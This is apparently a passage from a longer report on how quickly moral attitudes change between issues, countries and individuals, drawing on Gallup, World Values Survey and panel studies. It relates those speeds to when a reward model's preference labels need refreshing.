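As an extreme case, suppose the 20 questions form four groups of five, with identical errors within each group. The expected number of false alarms in a year is still one, but they now come five at a time. The chance that at least one group shows five false drops is 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 10%. The real figure is between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 10, and probably well below 1 in 10, because the errors on gambling and on cloning animals are unlikely to match exactly. The churchgoer explanation also fits poorly with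 the results on divorce and premarital sex, because acceptance of both should have fallen too but did not fall significantly.

When a survey asks many questions, statisticians can reduce false alarms by requiring a larger change on each one. Keeping the chance of any false alarm among 20 questions at 5% raises the threshold from 5.7 points to about 8.7, or from 7.1 to about 10.9 with the smaller sample. A nine-point drop would exceed the new threshold for the larger sample but not for the smaller one. The correction makes false alarms less likely but misses many real changes. It also does little to show whether five moderate drops together are a coincidence.

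Record lows can also occur by chance. If opinion fluctuates around a constant level, the latest of 25 yearly readings has one chance in 25 of being the lowest. Gallup has tracked 16 of the behaviours since the early 2000s and the others for less time, so chance alone should produce roughly one record low a year, far fewer than the six in 2026. But three of the six (the death penalty, medical testing on animals and changing one's gender) reached their lows without a significant fall since 2025, so they may be the latest steps in slower declines.

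Gallup's breakdown by party is harder to trust. Gallup reports that independents' acceptance fell on six behaviours, including divorce by 14 points and gambling by 13, while Republicans' acceptance of divorce rose by 12. If half of the 750 respondents are independents and a quarter are Republicans, the margin of error for a change on an evenly divided question is about 10 points for independents and 14 for Republicans. The breakdown also involves 60 comparisons, so about three would normally appear significant by chance. The sharp, opposite changes on divorce within a year look more like the result of small samples than real shifts in opinion.

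Together, the five drops are more than chance alone would usually produce, so some real decline in acceptance is the likelier explanation. Gallup's description of its longer trend supports this, with the move towards more permissive attitudes having levelled off or reversed in recent years. The size of each drop is less certain, because these five behaviours get attention for having the largest falls, and the largest falls in any set of polls tend to be exaggerated by sampling error.

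### Whether the drops will last

A yearly poll gives little information about how fast opinion moved or whether it is already moving back. The May poll could have measured opinion of the five behaviours at the bottom of a brief dip or at a new level reached months before. Floyd died on 25 May 2020, about a week after Gallup's usual polling period, and most of the rise in the balance of opinion on Black Lives Matter had gone by September. A yearly poll in the first half of May would have missed that rise, while one in early June would have found a huge rise in 2020 and a huge fall a year later.

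Gallup's yearly poll may have picked up a temporary reaction to events in its abortion question. The share calling abortion morally acceptable reached a record high of 54% in 2024 and was 49% in 2026. The Supreme Court had ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, and abortion was a major issue in the 2024 election campaign. Acceptance might have risen in response and eased after the campaign. Even with a half-life of five months, a reaction to the ruling alone would have largely faded by May 2024, so new state laws and the campaign would have had to keep renewing it.

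Sampling error could also explain the five-point difference, which is smaller than the 5.7 points needed to show a real change between two polls, let alone 7.1. The 54% figure is also the highest in the series, and measuring a decline from a record high makes it look larger. A developer who updated a reward model's labels on abortion in 2024 may have captured an event effect, sampling error or neither.

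Moral acceptance of five behaviours fell in 2026. Assuming annotators' opinions track the poll, a developer who collects new labels now will have labels that are six to nine points off if the falls reverse, and one who keeps labels from 2025 will be off by the same amount if they last.

The 2026 round of the General Social Survey will provide the first independent check, at least on sexual morality, because its interviewers worked from April to November with a different sample. Gallup's next poll, in May 2027, will test all five. If an unusual sample produced the falls, most of the figures should return to about their 2025 levels. Downey predicted such a return after acceptance of same-sex relations fell seven points in 2023, but the next two readings did not move. If the 2027 figures stay near those of 2026, an unusual sample will be an unlikely explanation, but a swing lasting more than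 a year will still be possible. It would take another reading, in May 2028, to make that unlikely too.

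## How speeds differ between issues and countries

Attitudes toward same-sex relations have changed unusually fast, and the United States is only one country. Researchers can use the World Values Survey to compare how fast attitudes change across issues and countries.

Between 1981 and 2022, the share of the British public who considered homosexuality justifiable rose from 12% to 66%, or 1.3 percentage points a year, according to King's College London. Over the same period, acceptance of divorce rose from 18% to 64% (1.1 points a year), abortion from 14% to 48% (0.8), euthanasia from 20% to 47% (0.7) and suicide from 6% to 19% (0.3). Acceptance of homosexuality rose about four times as fast as acceptance of suicide.

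The speed can also change over time on a single issue. The Conversation puts British acceptance of homosexuality at 33% in 2009, so it rose by 0.75 points a year from 1981 to 2009 and by 2.5 points a year from 2009 to 2022.

Part of that acceleration comes from measuring in percentage points. Change in points tends to be fastest near 50%, because when 12% of people hold an opinion, few can spread it, and when 90% hold it, few are left to win over. Researchers therefore often use log odds, ln(p/(1−p)) for a share p. The best-fitting gap between two reward scores has the same formula, so if annotators' choices followed the polls, a speed in log odds would be the speed at which that gap goes out of date. British acceptance of homosexuality rose by 0.46 log odds a decade before 2009 and by 1.05 a decade afterwards, so the speed more than doubled even on this measure.

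### Countries moving apart

Between 1981 and 2022, the World Values Survey interviewed 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in at least two waves. Forty questions about values appeared in all seven waves. The countries' average answers grew further apart on 27 of them, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression. The standard deviation of those averages grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution and 61% for euthanasia.

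The table shows average answers in four places on the survey's ten-point card, where higher numbers mean greater acceptance.

| Question | Place | Earlier average | Later average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality, about 2000 to 2020 | Canada | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Homosexuality, about 2000 to 2020 | Hong Kong | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Divorce, first survey to latest | Australia | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Divorce, first survey to latest | Pakistan | 1.9 | 2.4 |

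Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong over those two decades, so economic growth alone does not determine how fast attitudes change. Opinion in Hong Kong did change quickly on some questions. The share of people there who named responsibility as an important quality for children rose from 19% to 52%, while in Canada it fell from 53% to 47%. The share naming obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia but rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

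Most of the divergence between countries happened before about 2010. Average attitudes in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became steadily more tolerant, while those in Asia and Africa changed little. Neighbouring countries became more alike.

By 2020 the gap between Canada and Hong Kong on homosexuality was 2.7 points on the card, wider than the 2.3 points that Canadian opinion had moved in 20 years. If a vendor switched its hiring from one place to the other between two refreshes, the new preference labels could differ from the old ones more than they would after 20 years of opinion change in Canada.

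### Straight paths and reversals

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) uses survey data to trace how 40 countries moved on a map of values between about 1999 and 2023. The study was designed to test language models, which captured only part of the movement. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Each country's position combines 13 survey variables, including answers about abortion, homosexuality, the importance of God and trust in other people. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

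Joining a country's positions from wave to wave gives a path. Daryani and her co-authors measured its shape with a ratio called straightness:

straightness = distance from first position to last ÷ total distance travelled

A country that moves 0.2 units and then another 0.1 in the same direction has a straightness of 1. If it moves 0.2 units and then back 0.1, it has travelled 0.3 units but ended 0.1 from where it started, so its straightness is 0.33.

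Sampling error can make a straight path look bent. To account for this, the researchers randomly resampled each survey's respondents 2,000 times and recalculated the path each time, which gave a range of plausible values for how straight each country's path was.

| Class | Rule | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Path shorter than 0.13 units a decade | Colombia, Cyprus, Philippines, Russia |
| Directional | Whole range above 0.7 | Brazil, Canada, Germany, Kyrgyzstan, Netherlands, Romania, Serbia, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
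| Reversal | Whole range below 0.5 | India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea, Zimbabwe |
| Unclear | Everything else | 20 countries, including the United States, China, Mexico and Nigeria |

A right-angled turn also lowers straightness, so the researchers checked that each reversing country had doubled back. They also required a second, separately built index of values to show a bend. Vietnam's did not, so they put it in the unclear group.

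The number of stable countries depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.10 units a decade, only Colombia and the Philippines would count as stable, while at 0.16 at least 12 countries would. The reversals are also based on few surveys, since 26 of the 40 countries had only three in the period and their trends could change direction only once. For half the countries, two decades of surveys with at least 1,000 respondents each were not enough to show whether opinion was moving steadily or reversing.

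A country's position on the map can also hide changes in attitudes on a single question. Japan's reversal came only on the axis that includes homosexuality, and Indonesia's only on the axis that includes abortion.

### How many opinions barely move

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) keeps each question separate. It uses 408 questions from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which repeats each of its topics about once a decade. For every country that answered a question at least twice, it pairs an early set of answers with the latest one, giving 10,360 pairs from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022.

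They measured the change within each pair with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the answers, so moving from "very bad" to "very good" counts for more than moving to "fairly bad". To calculate it, one adds up, for each answer option, the share of people who chose that option or an earlier one, then finds how much each of these running totals changed between the two years. With evenly spaced options, the distance W is the average size of those changes, excluding the last option, whose total is always 100%.

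In Bangladesh, for example, 1.0% of people thought army rule was a very good way to govern in 1996, 5.8% fairly good, 23.1% fairly bad and 70.1% very bad. In 2018 the shares were 13.1%, 25.9%, 22.2% and 38.9%. The first three running totals rose by about 12, 32 and 31 points, so W is about 0.25.

On a question with two options, W is the change in percentage points divided by 100, so a change from a 60–40 split to a 40–60 split gives a W of 0.20. If annotators' choices changed this way, the best-fitting gap between two reward scores would go from +0.41 to −0.41.

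| Size of shift | W | Pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely moved | 0.03 or less | 2,607 | 25% |
| Moderate | Between 0.03 and 0.10 | 5,535 | 53% |
| Strong | 0.10 to just under 0.20 | 1,828 | 18% |
| Very strong | 0.20 or more | 390 | 4% |

The true share of opinions that barely moved may be higher than a quarter. Even if opinion on an evenly divided yes-or-no question had not moved, two surveys of 1,000 people each would differ by more than three points nearly one time in five.

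The shares can't be converted directly into speeds, because the two surveys are anywhere from about five to more than 30 years apart. Over 20 years, a W of 0.03 is equivalent to a change of 0.15 percentage points a year on a two-option question, and a W of 0.20 to one point a year. Many of the questions also concern government, work or the environment, so the figures describe public attitudes in general, not just moral ones.

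Large shifts often leave the most common answer unchanged, so checking only that answer would miss most of them. Among the pairs that moved by more than 0.03, 68% had the same most common answer in both years. In Bangladesh, "very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018, although its share had fallen by 31 points.

### Arguments as a predictor of speed

Moral argument theory, which Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling proposed in 2015, tries to explain why some opinions move faster than others. According to *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025), arguments about harm, fairness and liberty carry weight with almost everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity carry weight mainly with moral conservatives. Supporters of same-sex marriage usually appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority. A liberal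 who hears both sides finds only the supporters' arguments persuasive, but either side could persuade a conservative, so over time more people move towards support than away from it.

In this theory, a position has an argument advantage if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite position. To measure this, Strimling and his co-authors asked 965 people in the United States and Greece how well different arguments applied to each side of an issue. A position's score is the average rating of the harm, fairness and liberty arguments for it, minus the average for the other side. Accepting homosexuality scored 0.57, the highest of any position they measured. Accepting divorce scored 0.44, abortion 0.20 and lying 0.01. The American and Greek scores were nearly identical.

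In the mathematical version, each person has a small chance d at each step of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. If that opinion differs from their own, they switch with probability s. The exception is a liberal who already holds the advantaged position, who switches away with the lower probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage. Let q be the share of liberals in the population, l the share of liberals who hold the advantaged position, and p the share of everyone who holds it. Most switches in one direction cancel switches in the other. What remains is the group of liberals who would otherwise have switched away, so adding the equations for liberals and conservatives gives:

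change in p at each step = d × s × a × q × l × (1 − p)

Opinion therefore moves faster when the advantage is larger and when there are more liberals.

Early experiments gave mixed results on the theory's central premise, that different kinds of arguments persuade different people. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine issues, and the results supported the premise.

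### Testing the theory on past and future opinion

Stockholm University reports that the first large test of the theory, in 2019, compared argument scores with American opinion trends on 74 issues. Positions better supported by harm and fairness arguments had gained ground faster. The theory accounts for the contrast between gay rights, where opinion moved dramatically, and abortion rights, where Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues note that it had barely moved. Strimling attributes slow change on euthanasia and pornography to powerful arguments on both sides. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a later test on 35 policies, which found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in support.

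Both tests were retrospective, which leaves room for doubt. People who rated the arguments after opinion had changed may have found the winning side's fairer because it was winning. Forecasts made before opinion changes are a better test.

In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) published forecasts for 102 American opinions for every second year up to 2030. They first tested the method by forecasting the 2018 General Social Survey from 2010. They then compared their new forecasts with the survey's 2021 round, which included 60 of the opinions. The table gives the typical error in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error).

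| Forecasting method | 2010 to 2018 | 2018 to 2021, all 60 opinions | 2018 to 2021, without 14 event-related opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument advantage | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Extending the past trend | 5.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Assuming no change | 6.7 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

The argument scores reduced the error by a third over eight years compared with assuming no change, but by only 0.3 points over three years. The method predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of the 60 opinions, compared with 60% for past trends and 50% for guessing. The 68% is weaker evidence than it would be for 60 unrelated questions, because the opinions fall into only 21 themes.

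The 14 opinions in the last column concerned police violence, the treatment of Black Americans, and free speech for racists and for people who advocate a military takeover. George Floyd's murder and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol probably shifted opinion on these subjects. Leaving out the 14 opinions improves the results, but the researchers decided to exclude them after seeing the data. The survey's move online had also cut its response rate from 60% to 17%, which would have made any forecast look worse.

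The 2025 study extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies, using the World Values Survey, the European Values Study and the International Social Survey Programme. Argument advantage and speed had a correlation of 0.63, so argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the differences in speed between issues. Acceptance of homosexuality rose fastest, by 0.64 log odds a decade, which nearly doubles the odds. The ranking of issues by speed was much the same in earlier and later periods. Change toward the position with the argument advantage was faster in societies with more liberal moral views.

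The theory also clearly failed on some issues. Equal rights for legal immigrants had an advantage of 0.47, one of the highest, yet support fell by 0.24 log odds a decade. Strimling and his co-authors suggest that rising immigration raised economic worries that moral arguments don't capture. Acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly, although the arguments favour the opposite view. Opinion on soft drugs moved almost as fast as opinion on homosexuality, although its advantage was less than half as large.

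### The declines since 2022

The World Values Survey cannot yet show whether the recent fall in American acceptance of same-sex relations has also occurred in other countries. Its seventh wave closed in April 2024 with the addition of data from India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study. Fieldwork for the eighth wave began in January 2024 and was planned to run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*. Saha and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the new wave had still not been released. Some countries in the parallel European survey will not start until 2027, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* (2025).

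A commercial poll does suggest a wider decline. *Survey Finds Global Decline in Acceptance of LGBTQ+ People* (Ellerton, 2026) reports that Ipsos questioned 19,019 people in 26 countries in April and May 2026 and found that 66% supported marriage or some other legal recognition for same-sex couples, eight percentage points lower than in 2021. Ipsos considers its samples representative of the general population in only 16 of the 26 countries, because too few people are online in the others.

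The declines are hard to explain with moral argument theory. When a position has an advantage, every term in the formula for p is positive, so support for it can grow more slowly or stall but never fall. Accepting homosexuality has the largest advantage of any position in the 2025 study. Yet acceptance of same-sex relations in Gallup's polls rose by 0.62 log odds a decade between 2001 and 2022, close to the worldwide rate, and then fell by nine percentage points in four years.

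The model is also wrong about the parties. It predicts that conservatives will move towards the advantaged position as long as more liberals than conservatives hold it, and fastest when the gap is widest. Republican support for same-sex marriage was 32 points below Democratic support in 2022, and it then fell by 18 points. Party is only a rough guide to moral outlook, and conservatives may hear mostly from other conservatives, but in the model such isolation would stop their views from moving and would not reverse them.

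The theory has a better record over eight years than over three, which fits the defence that events can move opinion temporarily but arguments determine its direction in the long run. However, acceptance of same-sex relations has stayed below its 2022 level at four yearly readings, while the events of 2020 shifted views of Black Lives Matter for only a few months. Acceptance of same-sex relations also fell between 1973 and 1991 among Americans who were already adults, so opinion can move against the arguments for nearly two decades.

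The arguments may also have changed. If opponents now rely more on claims about harm or unfairness, the advantage may have shrunk. The theory assumes that advantages are stable, but as of 2025 nobody had tested this directly. Comparing new ratings of the arguments with the old ones would be an inexpensive test.

Argument scores are therefore a fair guide to which opinions will have moved most after a decade or more. For choosing a refresh date, it is more useful to know the direction of change over the next three or four years, which the scores predict poorly.

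### Speeds side by side

The table below gives all speeds in points a year. The 2025 study's figures for groups of countries are converted from log odds and apply when support is near 50%; at 20% or 80%, the same change in log odds would be about a third smaller in points. The last column shows how long opinion would take to move five points at that speed.

| Opinion | Place and period | Points a year | Years to move five points | Source |
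|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing in self-defence is justifiable | 16 countries | 0.0 | – | Strimling and colleagues |
| Lying is justifiable | 38 countries | −0.2 | 29 | Strimling and colleagues |
| Suicide is justifiable | Britain, 1981–2022 | +0.3 | 16 | King's College London |
| Average of 504 attitude questions | United States | 0.3 | 15 | Rosenfeld |
| Abortion is justifiable | 93 countries | +0.6 | 8 | Strimling and colleagues |
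| Legal immigrants should have equal rights | 25 countries | −0.6 | 8 | Strimling and colleagues |
| Divorce is justifiable | 93 countries | +0.9 | 6 | Strimling and colleagues |
| Divorce is justifiable | Britain, 1981–2022 | +1.1 | 4.5 | King's College London |
| Same-sex relations are morally acceptable | United States, 2001–2022 | +1.5 | 3.4 | Gallup |
| Same-sex couples should have legal recognition | 26 countries, 2021–2026 | −1.6 | 3.1 | Ellerton |
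| Homosexuality is justifiable | 92 countries | +1.6 | 3.1 | Strimling and colleagues |
| Same-sex relations are morally acceptable | United States, 2022–2026 | −2.3 | 2.2 | Gallup |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | Britain, 2009–2022 | +2.5 | 2.0 | The Conversation |
| Support for Black Lives Matter | United States, June to September 2020 | −46 (yearly rate) | 0.1 | Pew Research Center |

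## Asking the same people again: three interviews over four years, five sessions over two weeks

Nearly all the speeds in that table come from repeated cross-sections, which show how far average opinion moved but not whether the individuals who moved kept their new views. A panel can show this because it returns to the same people. This matters for preference labels because each label is one person's answer on one day, and the same person might answer differently a month later without a lasting change of mind.

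### Two models of a changed answer

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wrote down two models of how a person answers the same question year after year. In the updating model, each answer starts from the last one:

y_t = y_(t−1) + v_t

Here y_t is the answer at time t, and v_t is whatever has influenced the person since the previous interview, such as a friend coming out or a politician's speech. The influence carries forward into every later answer. In the settled model, each answer starts from a fixed personal level U, which formed before the first interview:

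y_t = U + v_t

Now v_t affects only that day's answer, and the next answer starts from U again.

The two models differ only in whether a change lasts. Under the settled model, a person's answers can still vary. The model fits someone who has never thought about a question and half guesses each time as well as it fits someone with firm convictions. The whole public can also shift for a while. The rise in support for Black Lives Matter in June 2020, for example, could have been a large v_t that millions of people shared before returning to their own levels.

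Suppose a respondent named Ruth answers the GSS question on same-sex relations, scored from 1 ("always wrong") to 4 ("not wrong at all"). She answers 1 in 2008 and 3 in 2010. The updating model predicts 3 for 2012 because it uses only her latest answer. The settled model predicts 2, the average, because it treats both answers as equally good evidence of a fixed attitude.

Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one equation:

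E(y₃) = α + φβ·y₂ + (1 − φ)β·y₁

E(y₃) is the expected answer at the third interview. The number β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict it, from 0 if people answer at random to nearly 1 if they are very consistent. The number φ is the second answer's share of that predictive weight. When φ is 0.5, both earlier answers count equally, as the settled model requires. When φ is near 1, almost only the second answer counts, as in the updating model. The constant α adjusts for the average.

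Researchers estimate α, β and φ from the whole sample. If the average answer is 2.5 at every interview and β is 0.8, then α is 0.5, and Ruth's prediction depends on φ as follows.

| φ | Weight on 2010 answer (3) | Weight on 2008 answer (1) | Predicted answer in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 2.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0 | 2.90 |

Ruth's answer in 2012 would prove little, since she might say 3 by chance under either model. Researchers have to check which model's predictions are closer to the answers of hundreds or thousands of people.

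### Why two interviews are not enough

After two interviews, Ruth's move from 1 to 3 fits both models equally well. The third interview shows whether people who changed their answer kept the new one.

If someone answers a yes-or-no question with no and then yes, the settled model implies that the third answer is as likely to match the first as the second, because the order of the answers carries no information. Half of the people who changed should therefore keep their new answer by chance, and only a share above half is evidence of lasting change.

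Kiley and Vaisey applied this to a GSS question on whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. By chance, about 129 of them would have kept the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey counted the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as having changed their minds.

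That count is probably low. Everyone who has truly changed keeps the new answer, but half of them would have given it again even without a lasting change, so an excess of 18 implies about 37 lasting changes, or 1.6% of the sample. On either count, at least 85% of the people who changed their answer between the first two interviews had not changed their minds for good.

A developer who asked the same annotators the same questions at two reward model updates would have a two-interview panel, with the same weakness. If a tenth of the annotators switched sides, the developer couldn't tell how many of them would switch back.

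### What 183 questions showed

Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 items on attitudes, beliefs and behaviour from three GSS panels, which covered 2006–2010, 2008–2012 and 2010–2014, with interviews about two years apart. They fitted the equation to each item twice, once with φ free and once with φ fixed at 0.5, and compared the two versions by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves as a model fits the data better and worsens with each extra number estimated.

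The version with φ fixed at 0.5 did better for 75 items, about 40%, so those items showed no sign of updating. They included many questions about abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. Even for the other items, φ was usually below 0.6. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, no more than 5% of people made a lasting change on any item, and fewer than 1% did on most items.

A question about confidence in the leadership of the federal executive branch had the highest φ. In the 2008–2012 panel φ was 0.95, because Barack Obama had replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews and people were judging a different president. In the 2010–2014 panel, when Obama was in office throughout, φ was 0.57. If a question's subject changes while its wording stays the same, the new answers look like lasting changes of mind.

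Gay rights were the clearest exception among moral questions. All six gay rights items showed updating, and the same-sex marriage item had the highest φ in its group. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to unusual public attention and to political leaders, including Obama, coming out in favour of same-sex marriage during those years. The result agrees with Kranjac and Wagmiller's finding, from separate samples, that most of the rise in acceptance after 2002 took place within cohorts.

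Some people made lasting changes to their views on moral questions that had no comparable campaign, including premarital sex, abortion in cases of rape or poverty, and sex between teenagers. The last of these was one of the five behaviours that lost acceptance in Gallup's 2026 poll. Few people made a lasting change on such questions in any two-year period.

Age mattered less than theories of impressionable youth predict. Of the 108 items with some updating, only 22 showed a consistent difference by age. People aged 30 or under updated more on most of those, and on a few, such as general trust in other people, nobody over 30 updated at all. Older people updated more on eight items, such as whether ageing parents should live with their children.

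### A stricter test on the same panels

Kiley and Vaisey's equation predicts only the third answer, which wastes some information. Someone who answers yes, yes and then no provides almost no information about φ, because both earlier answers lead to the same wrong prediction. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, therefore fitted versions of the two models to all three answers at once. If people update, answers two years apart should be more alike than answers four years apart, whereas if opinions are settled, the time between interviews should not affect how alike the answers are.

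They analysed each panel separately. Most of the 183 items appeared in all three panels, which gave 536 combinations of item and panel, each covering three interviews. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, and the remaining 13% were inconclusive. The settled model fitted better in all three panels for 69 items. The updating model did so for only three, which were reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because getting a gun usually changes the answer for years, and the updating model should detect lasting changes like that.

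Updating appeared in 59% of items in the 2020 analysis but in only 16% of data sets in the analysis a year later. Part of that drop comes from the way the data were analysed. Splitting the data into separate panels leaves fewer people in each, which makes a small lasting change harder to detect, and the scoring favours the simpler model, without updating, when the evidence is weak. The earlier analysis pooled the panels, so it registered updating if it happened in any one of them. In the separate panels, 58 items looked settled in one and updating in another.

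### What the test cannot detect

The equation's most serious limit for judging public opinion is that it can miss a shift of the whole population. If everyone moves one point up the scale between interviews, the constant α rises by one, but φ and β stay the same because they reflect how people move relative to one another.

Marijuana legalisation may be an example. Kiley and Vaisey found consistent answers and weak updating on this question, and concluded that cohort replacement had driven most of the change in opinion. But *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief change* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2026) reports that support in the GSS rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later. With about 1.6% of adults replaced each year, replacement could have added at most 16 points in a decade, even if every new adult favoured legalisation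 and every adult who died opposed it. At least a third of the rise must have come from people changing their minds. The 2021 analysis found updating on this question in at least one panel.

Measurement error creates a bias in the same direction. If Ruth misheard the question in 2010 and gave her real view in 2012, her answers would look like a passing change. Even if every real change lasted, her 2008 answer would help correct for the 2010 mistake, which pulls φ towards 0.5. The method therefore understates lasting change, by an amount nobody can calculate from these data alone.

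Other problems could push the estimate either way. A few people who make very large lasting changes can raise φ even if everyone else is only wavering. People who make a lasting change between every pair of interviews look like people who answer at random. Taking part in a panel may lead people to form firmer opinions, or to repeat what they said last time to be consistent. Kiley and Vaisey doubt that this explains their results, because many answers were too inconsistent for people to have been repeating themselves.

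Each panel also lasted only four years, and the last one ended in 2014, eight years before acceptance of same-sex relations began to fall in Gallup's polls. The panels are good evidence that some people who came to accept same-sex marriage around 2010 kept that view for at least two years, but they can't show whether those people have since changed their minds again.

### The reply from longer panels

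Longer panels give people more time to change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used six of them, from Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits. Some questions were repeated over as many as 36 years and 18 interviews. In Lersch's model, each person has a starting level and a straight-line trend, with temporary ups and downs around it.

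This model fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures, the settled model for 112, and the pure updating model for none. Lersch concluded that adults change in lasting ways as their lives change, and that the short American panels had not captured these changes.

The changes were small, however, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years, according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, that equals a change of about 3.5 percentage points in a person's chance of saying yes.

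Edelmann and his co-authors, who include Vaisey, argue that the two sides had asked whether people change when they should have asked how much. They applied Lersch's model to 609 items from seven panels in the same five countries and divided the variation in answers into three parts. V(D) is the share due to stable differences between people, V(C) is the share due to individuals' lasting trends, and the rest is fluctuation and error. Their measure compares the two systematic parts:

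ω = V(C) / (V(C) + V(D))

If stable differences account for 60% of the variation, lasting trends for 6% and fluctuation for 34%, then ω is 6/(60 + 6), or about 9%. Those figures are typical. The median ω was 9.4% and the highest was 26%, while ω for abortion and civil liberties was close to zero. On average, fluctuation accounted for more than four times as much variation as lasting change.

Public opinion can change a lot even when ω is small. Suppose everyone's chance of saying yes to an evenly divided question rises by ten points during a panel. That rise accounts for less than 1% of the variation in individual answers, because the differences between people are much larger. Edelmann and his co-authors similarly note that even a two-point change in support for gay marriage can have large consequences.

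The straight-line assumption is also a problem when someone grows more accepting for six years and then returns to their old view. They have no overall trend, so the model counts most of that movement as fluctuation. A revised version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 610 items, considers change that doesn't follow a straight line, and reaches the same conclusion. The newest study, an August 2026 conference paper called *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, tests prediction directly. On several questions in a British panel, allowing for people's lasting change did little to improve predictions of answers that weren't used to fit the model.

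The researchers now broadly agree on how much change lasts, even where they describe it differently. When one person gives a different answer two years later, it is safer to assume the change won't last. This doesn't apply to the public average, where individual wavering largely cancels out and a small shift that many people share remains.

### Many small changes or a few large ones

Panels are worse at showing who changed. Keskintürk and his co-authors break down an average change into the share of people who changed (the rate), how far they moved (the strength) and how far changes in one direction outweighed changes in the other. The average change is the product of the three, so very different patterns of individual change can produce the same ten-point rise.

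| What happened | Rate | Strength | Direction | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone became 10 points likelier to support the policy | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 | +10 points |
| One person in ten switched completely to support | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 | +10 points |
| One in five switched to support and one in ten to opposition | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1/3 | +10 points |

In simulations, panel data could narrow the range of plausible histories, but identifying the individuals who changed was reliable only under restrictive conditions. The marijuana answers, for example, fit both a slight shift among many people and a complete switch among a few.

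If everyone has shifted a little, any small group of annotators will reflect the change. But if one person in ten has switched completely, a random group of 20 has a 12% chance of including nobody who switched, and the new labels would then show no change.

### Sixty choices a session

GSS interviews are two years apart, so they can't show how much people's answers vary from one day to the next. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied this in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), using a task much closer to preference labelling. Participants saw descriptions of two invented kidney patients and chose which should get the only available kidney.

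Each description listed eight features: child dependents, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, alcohol consumption, past violent crimes, obesity and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. The researchers asked people to take part in five sessions of 60 choices, and each session took about 22 minutes. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who finished all five took a little over eight days.

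Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not recognise the pairs. Two pairs were easy, with seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other. The other four were more balanced. In one, patient A had waited longer (nine years against seven) and had fewer serious convictions (none against two), but patient B had more dependents (four against two) and would gain more years of life (15 against 10).

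The study began with 1,410 people. After excluding those who failed attention checks, for example by giving a kidney to a patient certain to reject it, the researchers analysed the 404 who had at least three valid sessions. Only 132 completed all five. People who keep returning are probably more careful than those who drop out, so the study may understate how much answers vary.

### Response stability

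Keswani and his co-authors define a person's response stability on a repeated pair as:

response stability = times the person chose their more common answer ÷ times the pair appeared

Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks patient A eight times scores 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.5, but someone choosing at random would average about 0.62 over ten showings because one answer usually comes up more often by luck.

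On average, people departed from their more common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Random choice would give about 38%, so the rate for the least stable pair was more than half of what guessing would produce. Answers were less stable on pairs that were harder for the person and among people who weighed more features, and slightly less stable among people who took longer to decide. Because instability was connected to how people made the decision, carelessness alone is unlikely to explain it.

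Wavering of this size would affect a reward model even if nobody's opinion had changed. Suppose 70% of annotators usually prefer one answer, and everyone departs from their usual choice 6% of the time. The recorded split is 67.6 to 32.4, and the best-fitting gap between the two reward scores falls from 0.85 to 0.74. If people depart from their usual choice 20% of the time, the split is 62 to 38 and the gap is 0.49. If annotators wavered 20% of the time at one refresh, perhaps because they were tired, and 6% at the next, the split would shift by 5.6 points without any change in moral opinion.

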